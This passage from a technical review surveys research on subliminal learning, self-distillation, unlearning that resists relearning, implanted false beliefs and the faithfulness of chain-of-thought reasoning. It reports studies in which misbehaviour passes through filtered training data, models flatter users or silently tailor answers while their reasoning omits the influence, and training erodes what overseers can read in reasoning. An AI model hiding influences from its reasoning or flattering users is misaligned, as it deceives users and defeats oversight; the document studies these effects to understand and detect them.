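Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over a full training run. They used a small network for reading handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on digits, using only the first ten outputs. The student began from the same random weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student then classified 55% of real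 digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The gradients behind this result were barely aligned. The cosine similarity between the gradient for matching the extra outputs and the gradient for reading digits averaged 0.0075 and was positive at only 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that would have helped with digits, digit accuracy dropped to 10.1%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

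Two students with the same starting weights matched the same outputs about equally well, yet only one of them could read digits. What a student learns therefore also depends on the path training takes, and a very small part of each training step can make the difference. The researchers needed labelled digits to identify the part to remove, so a developer can't use this method against a trait that nobody has identified.

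### The same direction in teacher and student

A teacher that merely has an instruction in its prompt has exactly the student's weights, so the argument above doesn't directly apply. It would apply if the instruction acted like a fixed change inside the model. Blank and colleagues found that it roughly does. For many requests x, they averaged two differences in activations, measured at the marker that opens the assistant's turn:

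v_teacher = average of [h₀(trait instruction, x) − h₀(neutral instruction, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral instruction, x) − h₀(neutral instruction, x)]

Here h₀ is the original model's activation. The teacher's vector captures the effect of the instruction, and the student's vector captures the effect of training on the numbers. During training, the two vectors became closely aligned for all the traits in the main test. A student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the trait vectors.

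Alignment alone could be a side effect, so the researchers also intervened on both vectors:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the student's vector to the untrained model | The model expresses the preference much more often |
| Reset the student's activations along its own vector to their original values | More than half of the preference disappears |
| Remove the teacher's vector while the instructed teacher writes numbers | Students trained on those numbers acquire almost no preference |
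| Add the teacher's vector, without the instruction, while the model writes numbers | Students trained on those numbers acquire the preference |

One direction in the activations is largely necessary and largely sufficient, both for writing numbers that carry the preference and for expressing that preference afterwards. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, adding the student's vector did not fully reproduce the effect of training, and removing it did not eliminate the effect. Subliminal learning was also much weaker overall in Gemma-3-4B.

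Blank and colleagues call the general process steering-vector distillation. A student trained on the outputs of a steered model learns to behave as if it were steered itself. The loss compared only next tokens in number lists, but training produced a specific direction in the student's internal activations that also affected its answers about animals.

### Traits that fail to transfer

The experiments covered 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering the untrained model directly with the teacher's vector never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these four preferences transferred through numbers either. Across all 16 animals, the correlation between the success of direct steering and the success of transfer was 0.75. Steering worked for peacocks, and that preference transferred after ten passes through the data but not after two.

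The proposed explanation is that the instruction to love frogs doesn't act much like a single fixed direction, so the student learns a vector that has little to do with frogs. Similarly, students trained on numbers from a model steered with a random vector picked up the vector but showed no recognisable trait. Training on outputs can therefore change a model's activations in a consistent way that no test of a named trait would detect.

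Hu and colleagues found that a student model can fail to learn a trait that is present in its training data, so the failure alone does not show that the data lacks the trait. Two Llama 3 models learned almost no animal preference from their own teachers' numbers, yet the prompt-recovery method could still identify the animal from those numbers. The preference appeared when the researchers changed how the student trained, either by adding 16 arbitrary tokens to its system prompt or by training only its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input.

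The topic of a teacher's preference seems to transfer to students fairly easily, but the attitude toward that topic transfers only sometimes. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that was told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they *love* in 39% of answers, almost as often as the students of the cat-loving teacher. When asked which animal they hate, two of the three almost never named a cat, while the third did so 60% of the time. For owls and crimson, the teacher's attitude did affect the students' answers.

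The same study measured changes in how students represented images, although their training included no images. Qwen3-VL-8B processes text and images in the same layers, so training on number lists can change how it represents a picture. After training, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated images as slightly closer to images of the teacher's topic. For animals and colours, the shift averaged 5.4% of the distance between images of the topic and images of similar things. The shift was about the same size whether the teacher loved the topic, hated it, or just thought about it.

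When the researchers used an animal student as the text encoder of an image generator, the generator drew that animal more often. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often than with the original encoder. Colours and art styles showed no comparable effect, even though the students' internal representations had shifted towards them. A measurable internal change may therefore not affect the behaviour being tested.

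### Weak signals and full distributions

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, explain which parts of an internal change are easy to recover from outputs. They steered a teacher with a known vector Δ and trained a student that could adjust only a vector of its own, with all the weights frozen. In this setting, J describes how the logits change with the vector. The derivation takes three short steps:

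1. To first order, the teacher's logits differ from the student's by JΔ.
2. Its probabilities therefore differ by ΛJΔ, where Λ = diag(p) − ppᵀ describes how the softmax responds to changes in the logits.
3. The gradient carries this difference back through Jᵀ, so the student's first step points along FΔ, where F is the average of JᵀΛJ.

F is called the Fisher matrix. It stretches directions that affect the number lists strongly and shrinks those that affect them weakly, so the first step can point somewhere quite different from Δ. Repeated steps correct this. If λ is the strength of a direction's effect on the outputs, the fraction of the teacher's vector that the student has recovered in that direction after k steps is

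1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

The student recovers 63% in 100 steps when ηλ = 0.01. When ηλ = 0.0001, it recovers only 1% in that time and needs 10,000 steps to reach 63%. If λ is zero, it recovers nothing, which is the earlier result that training does not move the student in a direction that has no effect on the training outputs.

When the student trained to match the teacher's full probabilities on just 500 lists of numbers, after 10,000 steps it had recovered 99% of the vector in the group of directions with the strongest effects and 77% in the group with the weakest. When it trained only on tokens sampled from the teacher, it fell far short of recovering the vector even with tens of thousands of lists. Sampling adds noise to the gradient. In the linear model, the noise remaining in each direction after training on N tokens has a variance of about 1/(Nλ), where λ is the strength of the direction's effect.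 If a direction's effect is 100 times weaker, the standard deviation of its noise is therefore ten times larger.

A developer using a self-teacher has its full output probabilities, which should make even faint internal shifts easier to recover. But Chen and colleagues' student had an unusually easy task, because it had the same adjustable vector as the teacher and nothing else to learn.

### Teachers with different weights

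*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether the shared start is necessary. It used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers had trained many versions with different random starting weights, data order or training text. Below, "same model" means that teacher and student had identical weights after pretraining, and "same random start" means only that they had identical weights before pretraining.

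The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to prefer an animal and trained students on its numbers. They also trained control students on numbers from the unmodified model. The table gives the share of runs in which the student's probability for the animal was higher than in any control run, and the median gain over the matching control among just those runs:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
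|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same random start, different text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

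Transfer clearly occurs between different models. Every row beats chance by a wide margin, and the largest gain among Pythia pairs that shared neither random start nor data order was 61 points. But transfer between models is usually much weaker than transfer within one model, and the medians overstate it in the weaker rows because they exclude runs that failed to beat the controls. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often came only after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text in general.

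Sharing a random initialization with the teacher helped in Pythia but not in OLMo. Having the same weights as the teacher when training on its outputs begins seems to matter most, and sharing only a common ancestor is a poor substitute.

Some transfer may rely on simple statistics. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, drawn according to how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. In Pythia, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the transfer within one model. In OLMo they produced 5% to 36%, so most of the signal there must lie in how the numbers depend on the request and on each other.

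When students instead matched the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text that the students had written, every student became more inclined towards the animal, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. This is probably not a serious problem for the shared-start explanation, because the trait was partly visible in the probabilities. A teacher trained to favour bears put bear-related words among its ten likeliest next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten likeliest tokens and excluded animal names, transfer within one model dropped sharply but did not disappear. In a similar test from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, almost no transfer remained.

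Tang and colleagues also found that the student's own state affects how much of the preference it picks up, apart from its relation to the teacher. They took models from different points in pretraining and again used full probabilities. Teachers from step 2,000 passed the preference on to students from late in pretraining, but late teachers, whose preference was stronger, passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000. This held for all 33 sets of models they tried.

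### The dispute about optimisers

Blank and colleagues reported that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss without transferring the preference. They traced the failure to a small fraction of weights with very large gradients, which outweighed the small component of the updates along the teacher's vector. They also saw no transfer when they trained all the model's weights instead of a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added for fine-tuning.

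Tang and colleagues dispute both requirements. In Pythia-160M, they got transfer with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate, and they got it while training all the weights, so neither condition is strictly required. But Blank and colleagues ran these tests on models more than 40 times larger and couldn't reproduce another group's success with plain gradient descent. The optimiser may well affect how easily a trait transfers at that size.

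The two students in Blank and colleagues' comparison started from the same weights and fitted the numbers about equally well, but only one acquired the preference, much as with the digit-reading students. A developer can't tell from the loss whether a student has acquired the preference.

### When the student writes its own text

The teacher wrote the number lists, whereas in on-policy distillation the student writes the text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether a harmful trait could pass through this narrower channel. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice, which made it misbehave more broadly. They then used that model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original.

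| Training signal | Misbehaviour after everyday requests | Misbehaviour after mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by the teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On the same tests, the original model misbehaved 6.7% of the time and the teacher 83.3%. The researchers had filtered harmful answers out of the teacher's text. The student in the middle row was trained without any text from the teacher, yet its misbehavior rate still moved most of the way towards the teacher's. In a further test on Qwen3-14B, they discarded the student's own harmful answers before every update, which removed 15% to 20% of samples. The student still misbehaved as often as it did without the filter, so the training was not just reinforcing its occasional harmful answers.

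The teacher also determined which kind of misbehaviour appeared. When the teacher had been trained to tutor badly on medical topics, its students gave harmful medical advice about 75% of the time, whether the distillation text came from a bad medical tutor or from a model that wrote bad sports summaries. When the teacher had been trained to write bad sports summaries, the rate was about 21% on both kinds of text. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which misbehaviour transfers and the data controls how much of it does.

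This teacher had different weights from the student, so its probabilities don't count as the student's own. But the training is almost the same as on-policy context distillation, where an instruction replaces the fine-tuning. If a developer tells the self-teacher to be "a ruthless critic" to get candid story reviews, the student may pick up traits of a ruthless critic beyond candour about stories. Filtering out rude reviews might not prevent this.

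### A model that relearns Korean

The experiments so far show that outputs can add something to a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied how to remove something. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They also trained an "oracle" with the same architecture on only the English, to show how a model behaves if it has never learned Korean.

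Next they trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random initial weights, to match the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text. The KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero for both students, so by the usual measure all three models now behaved alike, predicting English well and Korean badly.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean quickly, while the student with the random start took about as long as the oracle. The researchers found the same pattern with models that had learned arithmetic and then matched an oracle that had never seen multiplication or division. By this test, the models that had learned these skills before matching the oracle still had them as latent capabilities.

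This is the language-model version of the two-weight networks that both output zero but learn at very different speeds. It is a strong test because the matching included Korean text, and English text alone would hardly reveal the skill. The match was close but not exact, so the student's output distribution may have retained some trace of Korean. However, a student trained from random weights matched the oracle equally closely without needing any such trace.

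Lee and colleagues then replaced the oracle with models a developer could actually have. They suppressed the bilingual model's Korean with three existing unlearning methods, one of which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads Korean. The suppressed models relearned Korean quickly, but randomly initialised students trained to match them relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

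Hidden traits do pass from teacher to student in subliminal learning, but there the two models start from the same weights. A small change in the numbers therefore corresponds to the same internal direction in both the owl-loving teacher and its student. A randomly initialized student has no such correspondence with its teacher, and training doesn't push it to develop internal machinery for Korean if it can match the outputs without it. It will still copy any behavior that shows in the teacher's outputs. For example, one unlearning method left the arithmetic teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for another method, and the student trained on the first teacher's outputs was also less resistant to relearning.

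### Adding noise before distilling

Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method, called UNDO, has three stages:

1. Suppress the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Copy the suppressed model and damage all of the copy's weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs until it has recovered most of the wanted skills.

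The damage in the second stage follows the formula

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 gives a completely new one. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and for most settings simply shrinking the weights would probably do nearly as well.

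Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it then took more training. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the computation, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, the method helped little until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, it matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may be the larger saving, since nobody can reliably label an entire pretraining corpus.

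The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a model that Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. They tried to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from it, using α = 0.25 and no added noise. Resistance to relearning improved, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

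The method used in these experiments suggests a way to try removing flattery from an assistant, though none of the experiments did this. A developer could damage a copy of the assistant and train the copy to match the answers the undamaged assistant gives when instructed to be candid. All the targets would come from the assistant's own output distribution, but the damaged copy would be a different model, so this would be distillation from a closely related model rather than training purely on a model's own outputs. The developer would also have to repair every other skill that the damage affected.

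### Implanted beliefs

Studies of factual beliefs can also compare outward and inward change. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Another language model wrote the documents, so the model was not trained on its own outputs. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true. It also usually classified claims as true when they appeared only in a system prompt, although the prompted model often abandoned them when challenged and the fine-tuned model mostly did not. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, detected the absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. It failed to detect any of the claims about events after the model's training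 data ended, or three of five plausible claims about earlier events.

A belief added by training can have an internal representation like that of an ordinary belief, at least as far as a linear probe can detect, if it fits what the model already represents. Absurd claims trained in the same way, on the same kind of document, remained distinguishable from ordinary beliefs. The probe may have partly detected the documents' style, since they contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text. Slocum and colleagues warn that the model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe can distinguish.

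The contrast with prompting is a reason to be cautious about using a prompted model as its own teacher. A prompted model may repeat a claim and then drop it under pressure. A student trained to match that model in all situations, including arguments, would learn to drop the claim too. If the training covers only questions that don't challenge the claim, it doesn't determine whether the student will keep the claim in an argument.

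### Training that starts from the model's own weights

A training signal made from a model's own outputs always starts from the weights of the model it is meant to change. This makes it best suited to picking up whatever an instruction does inside the self-teacher, as the number experiments show, and least suited to removing an old skill or habit, as the Korean experiment shows. Training on candid reviews can give the flattering assistant a new internal direction while leaving the mechanism for flattery in place, and the training loss would look the same if only one of these had happened.

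When two models match on the training text but differ internally, the weights they started from are the most reliable explanation in these experiments, and a developer usually knows what those weights were. Starting weights don't explain every difference, though. In both the digit-reader experiment and the comparison of optimisers, students that shared starting weights and fitted the same outputs still ended up different. And a trait that is plainly visible in the teacher's probabilities can pass to almost any student, whatever weights it started from.

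The assistant's developer could therefore measure the average shift in activations that the instruction "be candid" causes in the original model, and compare it with the shift that training caused. If the two align, and resetting the activations along that direction brings the flattery back, the training probably installed something like the instruction. The relearning test, using a few flattering reviews, can check whether the old habit is still there. A fair comparison requires a student trained from random weights to give the same candid reviews, which for a large model would cost about as much as building another one.

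## Written reasoning and the computation behind it

Training that uses only a model's own outputs can directly change its written reasoning, because that reasoning is sampled output. It is less clear what such a change implies about the computation that produces the answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model's computation differing from its description of that computation. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They traced the activations and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

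It is easy to confuse the computation, which takes place in the activations, with the reasoning written before the answer or the explanation written after it. Claude wrote no reasoning before "95", so the example separates only the computation from the explanation, which came too late to affect the answer. If Claude had written out the carrying first, the network could have used those digits to produce the answer, and the schoolbook method might have become part of the computation.

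Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, rewarding agreement among samples would be a bad way to make its explanations accurate. The model would probably give the schoolbook account nearly every time, and the reward would reinforce that account.

Written reasoning can also differ from the model's actual computation. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, the researchers found activations representing the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation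 even on short prompts, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for the same link in longer reasoning, using a 14-billion-parameter model that analysed code for security flaws. Probes could tell from the activations whether the reasoning identified a vulnerability, but a classifier that read only the text did about as well. A more informative test was removing the probe's direction from the activations, which changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random directions were removed. This is modest evidence that the model used what it wrote about to reach its verdict.

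Even so, the reasoning was hard to judge. A jury of three language models received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and its labels exactly matched human labels 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%. Faithful reasoning, which reflects the computation behind the answer, can still be hard to check.

### How often reasoning mentions an influence

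Most researchers test faithfulness with planted hints, as in the earlier test for flattery. They keep the cases in which the hint changes the answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints that a user favoured some answer, the kind most relevant to flattery, the rate was 53.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

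These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used a keyword count on 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. It found a still higher rate, with the reasoning mentioning the hint in 88% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only 33%. In 55% of cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so a reader who sees only the answer misses most of these references. However, a keyword doesn't show that the model admitted being influenced.

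Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used a stricter standard. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to them. If a fraction f of answers follow the preference, and the reasoning states the decision in a fraction v of those, then the share of all answers that follow it silently is

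f(1 − v)

With f = 0.5 and v = 0.4, the share is 30%. Every model stated its decision more often when the preference was explicit than when the model had to infer it. Every model also did so more often when the preference came from the user's message than from tool material, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is, because the rate changes with how the preference is presented.

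All of these tests measure whether an influence appears in the written reasoning, not whether changing the reasoning would change the answer. Planted hints are also simpler than most influences on an assistant in ordinary use. For the flattering assistant, the equivalent of an unmentioned hint would be an author's proud tone that makes the review kinder, while only the prose style appears in the reasoning.

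Own-output training can lower these rates too, as the consistency experiments by Imran and colleagues showed.

### A self-teacher that has seen the solution

The largest reported changes in written reasoning come from self-teachers that are given a correct solution. The solution adds outside information, but the change in style comes from how the solution shifts the model's own output distribution.

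In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 hard mathematics problems with different amounts of help. They counted ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column divides their average count by their average length:

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens written | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
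|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution, without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Its own rewrite of the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the model used about 21 times fewer doubt words, largely because it wrote seven times less. Doubt words were also only a third as frequent in the text it wrote.

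This confident style is reasonable for a model that has the solution in front of it, but it causes problems when a model without the solution learns to write the same way. Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers that it had written without help lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Fine-tuning it instead on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view lowered its accuracy to 20.2%. Correctness alone can't explain the difference, since every answer in both sets was correct.

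On-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes and the self-teacher scores each token, had a similar effect. The model lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024 and about 15% on an easier competition. Qwen3-8B lost 12% on AIME 2024, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B lost 46%. GPT-5.4 counted an average of 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per answer before training and 9.2 after, using a broader definition than the word list.

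Context distillation discourages doubt because its implicit reward is high for text that suggests the writer had seen the context. "Wait, is that right?" suggests the writer had not, so it gets a low reward even where checking would help. Kim and colleagues found that student and self-teacher disagreed more on words expressing doubt, with KL divergences 1.9 to 6.8 times the average.

The paper also cites a fall in average token entropy, from 0.378 to 0.248, as evidence that the training reduced the model's internal uncertainty. But entropy is a property of the output distribution, so the fall shows only that the outputs became more concentrated. In Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, entropy barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.099.

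Asking the self-teacher to express more uncertainty helped only a little. Its use of doubt words rose from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below the 182.5 it used without the solution. Most of the student's loss in accuracy remained.

Short, confident reasoning isn't always worse. On chemistry questions, self-distillation shortened the answers and improved accuracy. The researchers suggest this is because the chemistry set has only six main types of problem, and its test questions are much like the training questions. A model that has learned a routine for each type needs to explore less. In mathematics, by contrast, the model trained on about 14,000 varied problems and was tested on unfamiliar ones.

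### Losses that grow with the length of the reasoning

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found the same kind of damage in five "thinking" models, which have training in writing long reasoning before they answer. They trained each with a self-teacher that saw full solutions, then averaged accuracy over three mathematics competitions:

| Model | Before | After |
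|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The worst loss, for Qwen3-1.7B, was 17% of its original accuracy. OLMo's was small enough that it means little alone.

The losses appeared mainly at high token limits. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they finished sooner. With 32,000 tokens or more, the original models improved by using the extra tokens, while the trained models stopped early and gained less. A developer who tested only at the lower limits could conclude that the training had worked.

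The loss came from giving the teacher a solution, not from limiting training answers to 4,096 tokens. Under the same limit, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as teacher. The student averaged 37.2% before training. Training raised this to 39.2% when the teacher had no solution in its context, and lowered it to 35.0% when the teacher had one. A self-teacher that saw only the final answer did less damage than one that saw every step. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B, switching off the reasoning mode during training and back on for the test also avoided the loss.

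In the same experiment, a student on its way to a wrong answer wrote "But wait". The teacher with access to the answer gave "wait" about 140 times less probability than the student had. In another attempt, which reached the correct answer, this teacher gave "but" over 300,000 times less probability than the student had. Without access to the answer, the same teacher supported such words.

A related measure is the share of positions that are forks, where no next token has a probability above 0.25. Forks made up about 8.3% of positions under Qwen3-4B's ordinary distribution and 3.5% when the model was given the full solution. With the solution, the self-teacher can reach the answer without exploring alternatives, and its targets train the student not to explore them either.

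The trained students' wording changed little, however. Across the five models, verification, backtracking and hedging words together fell from 11.9 to 11.3 per 1,000 tokens, or about 5%. The students used fewer of these words in total mainly because they wrote less. Kaur and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish what caused the loss of accuracy.

### Whether expressed doubt does any work

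A word such as "wait" could matter because later tokens depend on it. Once the model has written it, a recalculation becomes a likely continuation, and the recalculation may find a mistake. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model goes wrong at each with probability 0.05. If it checks 80% of its steps, and a check catches 60% of mistakes, the chance that no mistake survives is

(1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6))²⁰ = 0.59

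If the model checks only 20% of its steps, the chance falls to 0.41. With three steps, it falls only from 0.92 to 0.87. This fits the pattern of larger losses on long problems, but the loss in this example comes from skipping checks. Removing the word would do harm only if the model then checked less, and adding it would help only if a check followed.

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a self-distilled model made a mistake that a check could catch. The problem was to count the ways to fill a grid with digits under two conditions. The model worked out that the top row had to add up to 8, but counted the possibilities without applying this and answered 1,000. A model trained with rewards for correct final answers rechecked its conditions several times and reached the correct answer, 45.

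To test the effect of doubt directly, the researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers but penalised the ten doubt words wherever they appeared. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This is the best evidence that suppressing doubt can itself reduce accuracy. But the penalty also applied to useful steps in correct solutions, so some of the drop could come from punishing good reasoning in general. A comparison run that penalised equally common but neutral words would help separate these two effects.

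Experiments that block the words without changing the weights suggest the opposite. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and similar words. QwQ-32B's answers on mathematics competitions became 16% to 31% shorter. Its accuracy went from 73.3% to 71.3% on AIME 2024 and from 66.7% to 68.0% on AIME 2025, changes of less than one problem in 30. Another model's accuracy fell more on one visual reasoning test, from 34.8% to 27.5%. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making such words less likely saved about 1,000 tokens per answer on a broad set of mathematics problems, with little change in accuracy.

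These results show that models can often do without the particular words they use when checking their work. They don't show that models can do without checking, because Wang and colleagues found that a model could still check its work using other words. Its weights were intact, so it kept what it had learned about checking. Self-distillation changes the weights, so it could remove the habit of checking along with the vocabulary.

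Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, provide a more direct reason to doubt the word counts. They repeated self-distillation with full solutions and measured two possible faults: a lack of doubt, and references to a solution that the student couldn't see. The results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three competitions, were:

| Training | Accuracy | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens | Answers that cite a reference |
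|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 13.7 | 13.6% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 52.5% | 13.9 | 66.7% |
| Self-distillation with a steered teacher | 61.1% | 15.0 | 13.1% |

(The untrained model's 13.6% probably includes false alarms, since the search also matched phrases such as "the user said".)

Accuracy fell by seven points, while words expressing doubt did not become less frequent. The more obvious fault was that two-thirds of answers appealed to a solution that wasn't there, and such appeals can replace an actual derivation.

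In the last row, the researchers used steering vectors to make the self-teacher reconsider more and cite the solution less, then trained the student on the self-teacher's probabilities. Correcting only one of these faults recovered part of the lost accuracy, while correcting both raised accuracy slightly above the original model's, by about six answers out of 360. This method requires access to the teacher's activations, so it uses more than the model's own output distributions. When the researchers requested the same two changes in the self-teacher's prompt instead, the student did worse than it did with ordinary self-distillation.

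The experiments suggest that written reasoning helps when it leads the model to recalculate or try another approach. They do not show that doubt improves reasoning in general. Doubt words often accompany these steps, but a student model can keep using the words after it stops taking the steps. All of this evidence comes from small models, and most of it from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to measure whether doubt helps a model review a story.

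### Feedback on the answer alone

A developer might try to leave the reasoning alone and apply the training signal only to the final answer. This does not protect the reasoning. If z is the reasoning, a the answer and r(a) a reward that depends only on the answer, the average update is

E[(r(a) − r̄) × (∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, z))]

The first gradient belongs to the reasoning. Reasoning that tends to lead to rewarded answers becomes more likely, although nobody scored it.

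Suppose the flattering assistant lists a story's faults in its reasoning half the time. It opens its review with criticism 80% of the time after such a list and 10% of the time without one. If critical reviews earn a reward of 1 and others 0, the average reward is 0.45, and the push on the logit for listing faults is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.45) = +0.175. If praise earns the reward instead, the push is −0.175, and the assistant learns to leave the faults out of its reasoning as well as its review.

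The developer could drop the first gradient and update only on the answer's tokens. But the same weights also produce the reasoning, so this update can still change the reasoning, much as training on number lists changed a model's answer about animals.

Rewarding only correct final answers can also change a model's written reasoning. In Kim and colleagues' comparison runs, which used this kind of reward, expressions of uncertainty in the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning rose from 21.4 to 24.4 per answer. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of reward made doubt words rarer when the reasoning mode was on and much more common when it was off. The direction of the change seems to depend on how much doubt the model expressed to begin with.

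The same argument applies to rewards computed from the model's own outputs, such as majority voting. Majority voting favours whichever style of reasoning most often reaches the most common answer, even if the reasoning is careless and the answer is wrong.

This matters for oversight because people often read a model's reasoning hoping to find things the answer leaves out. If training discourages something in the answers, it may also disappear from the reasoning while the underlying tendency remains. Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make reasoning more open. Young describes earlier work in which models rewarded this way became only modestly better at acknowledging hints before the gains levelled off.

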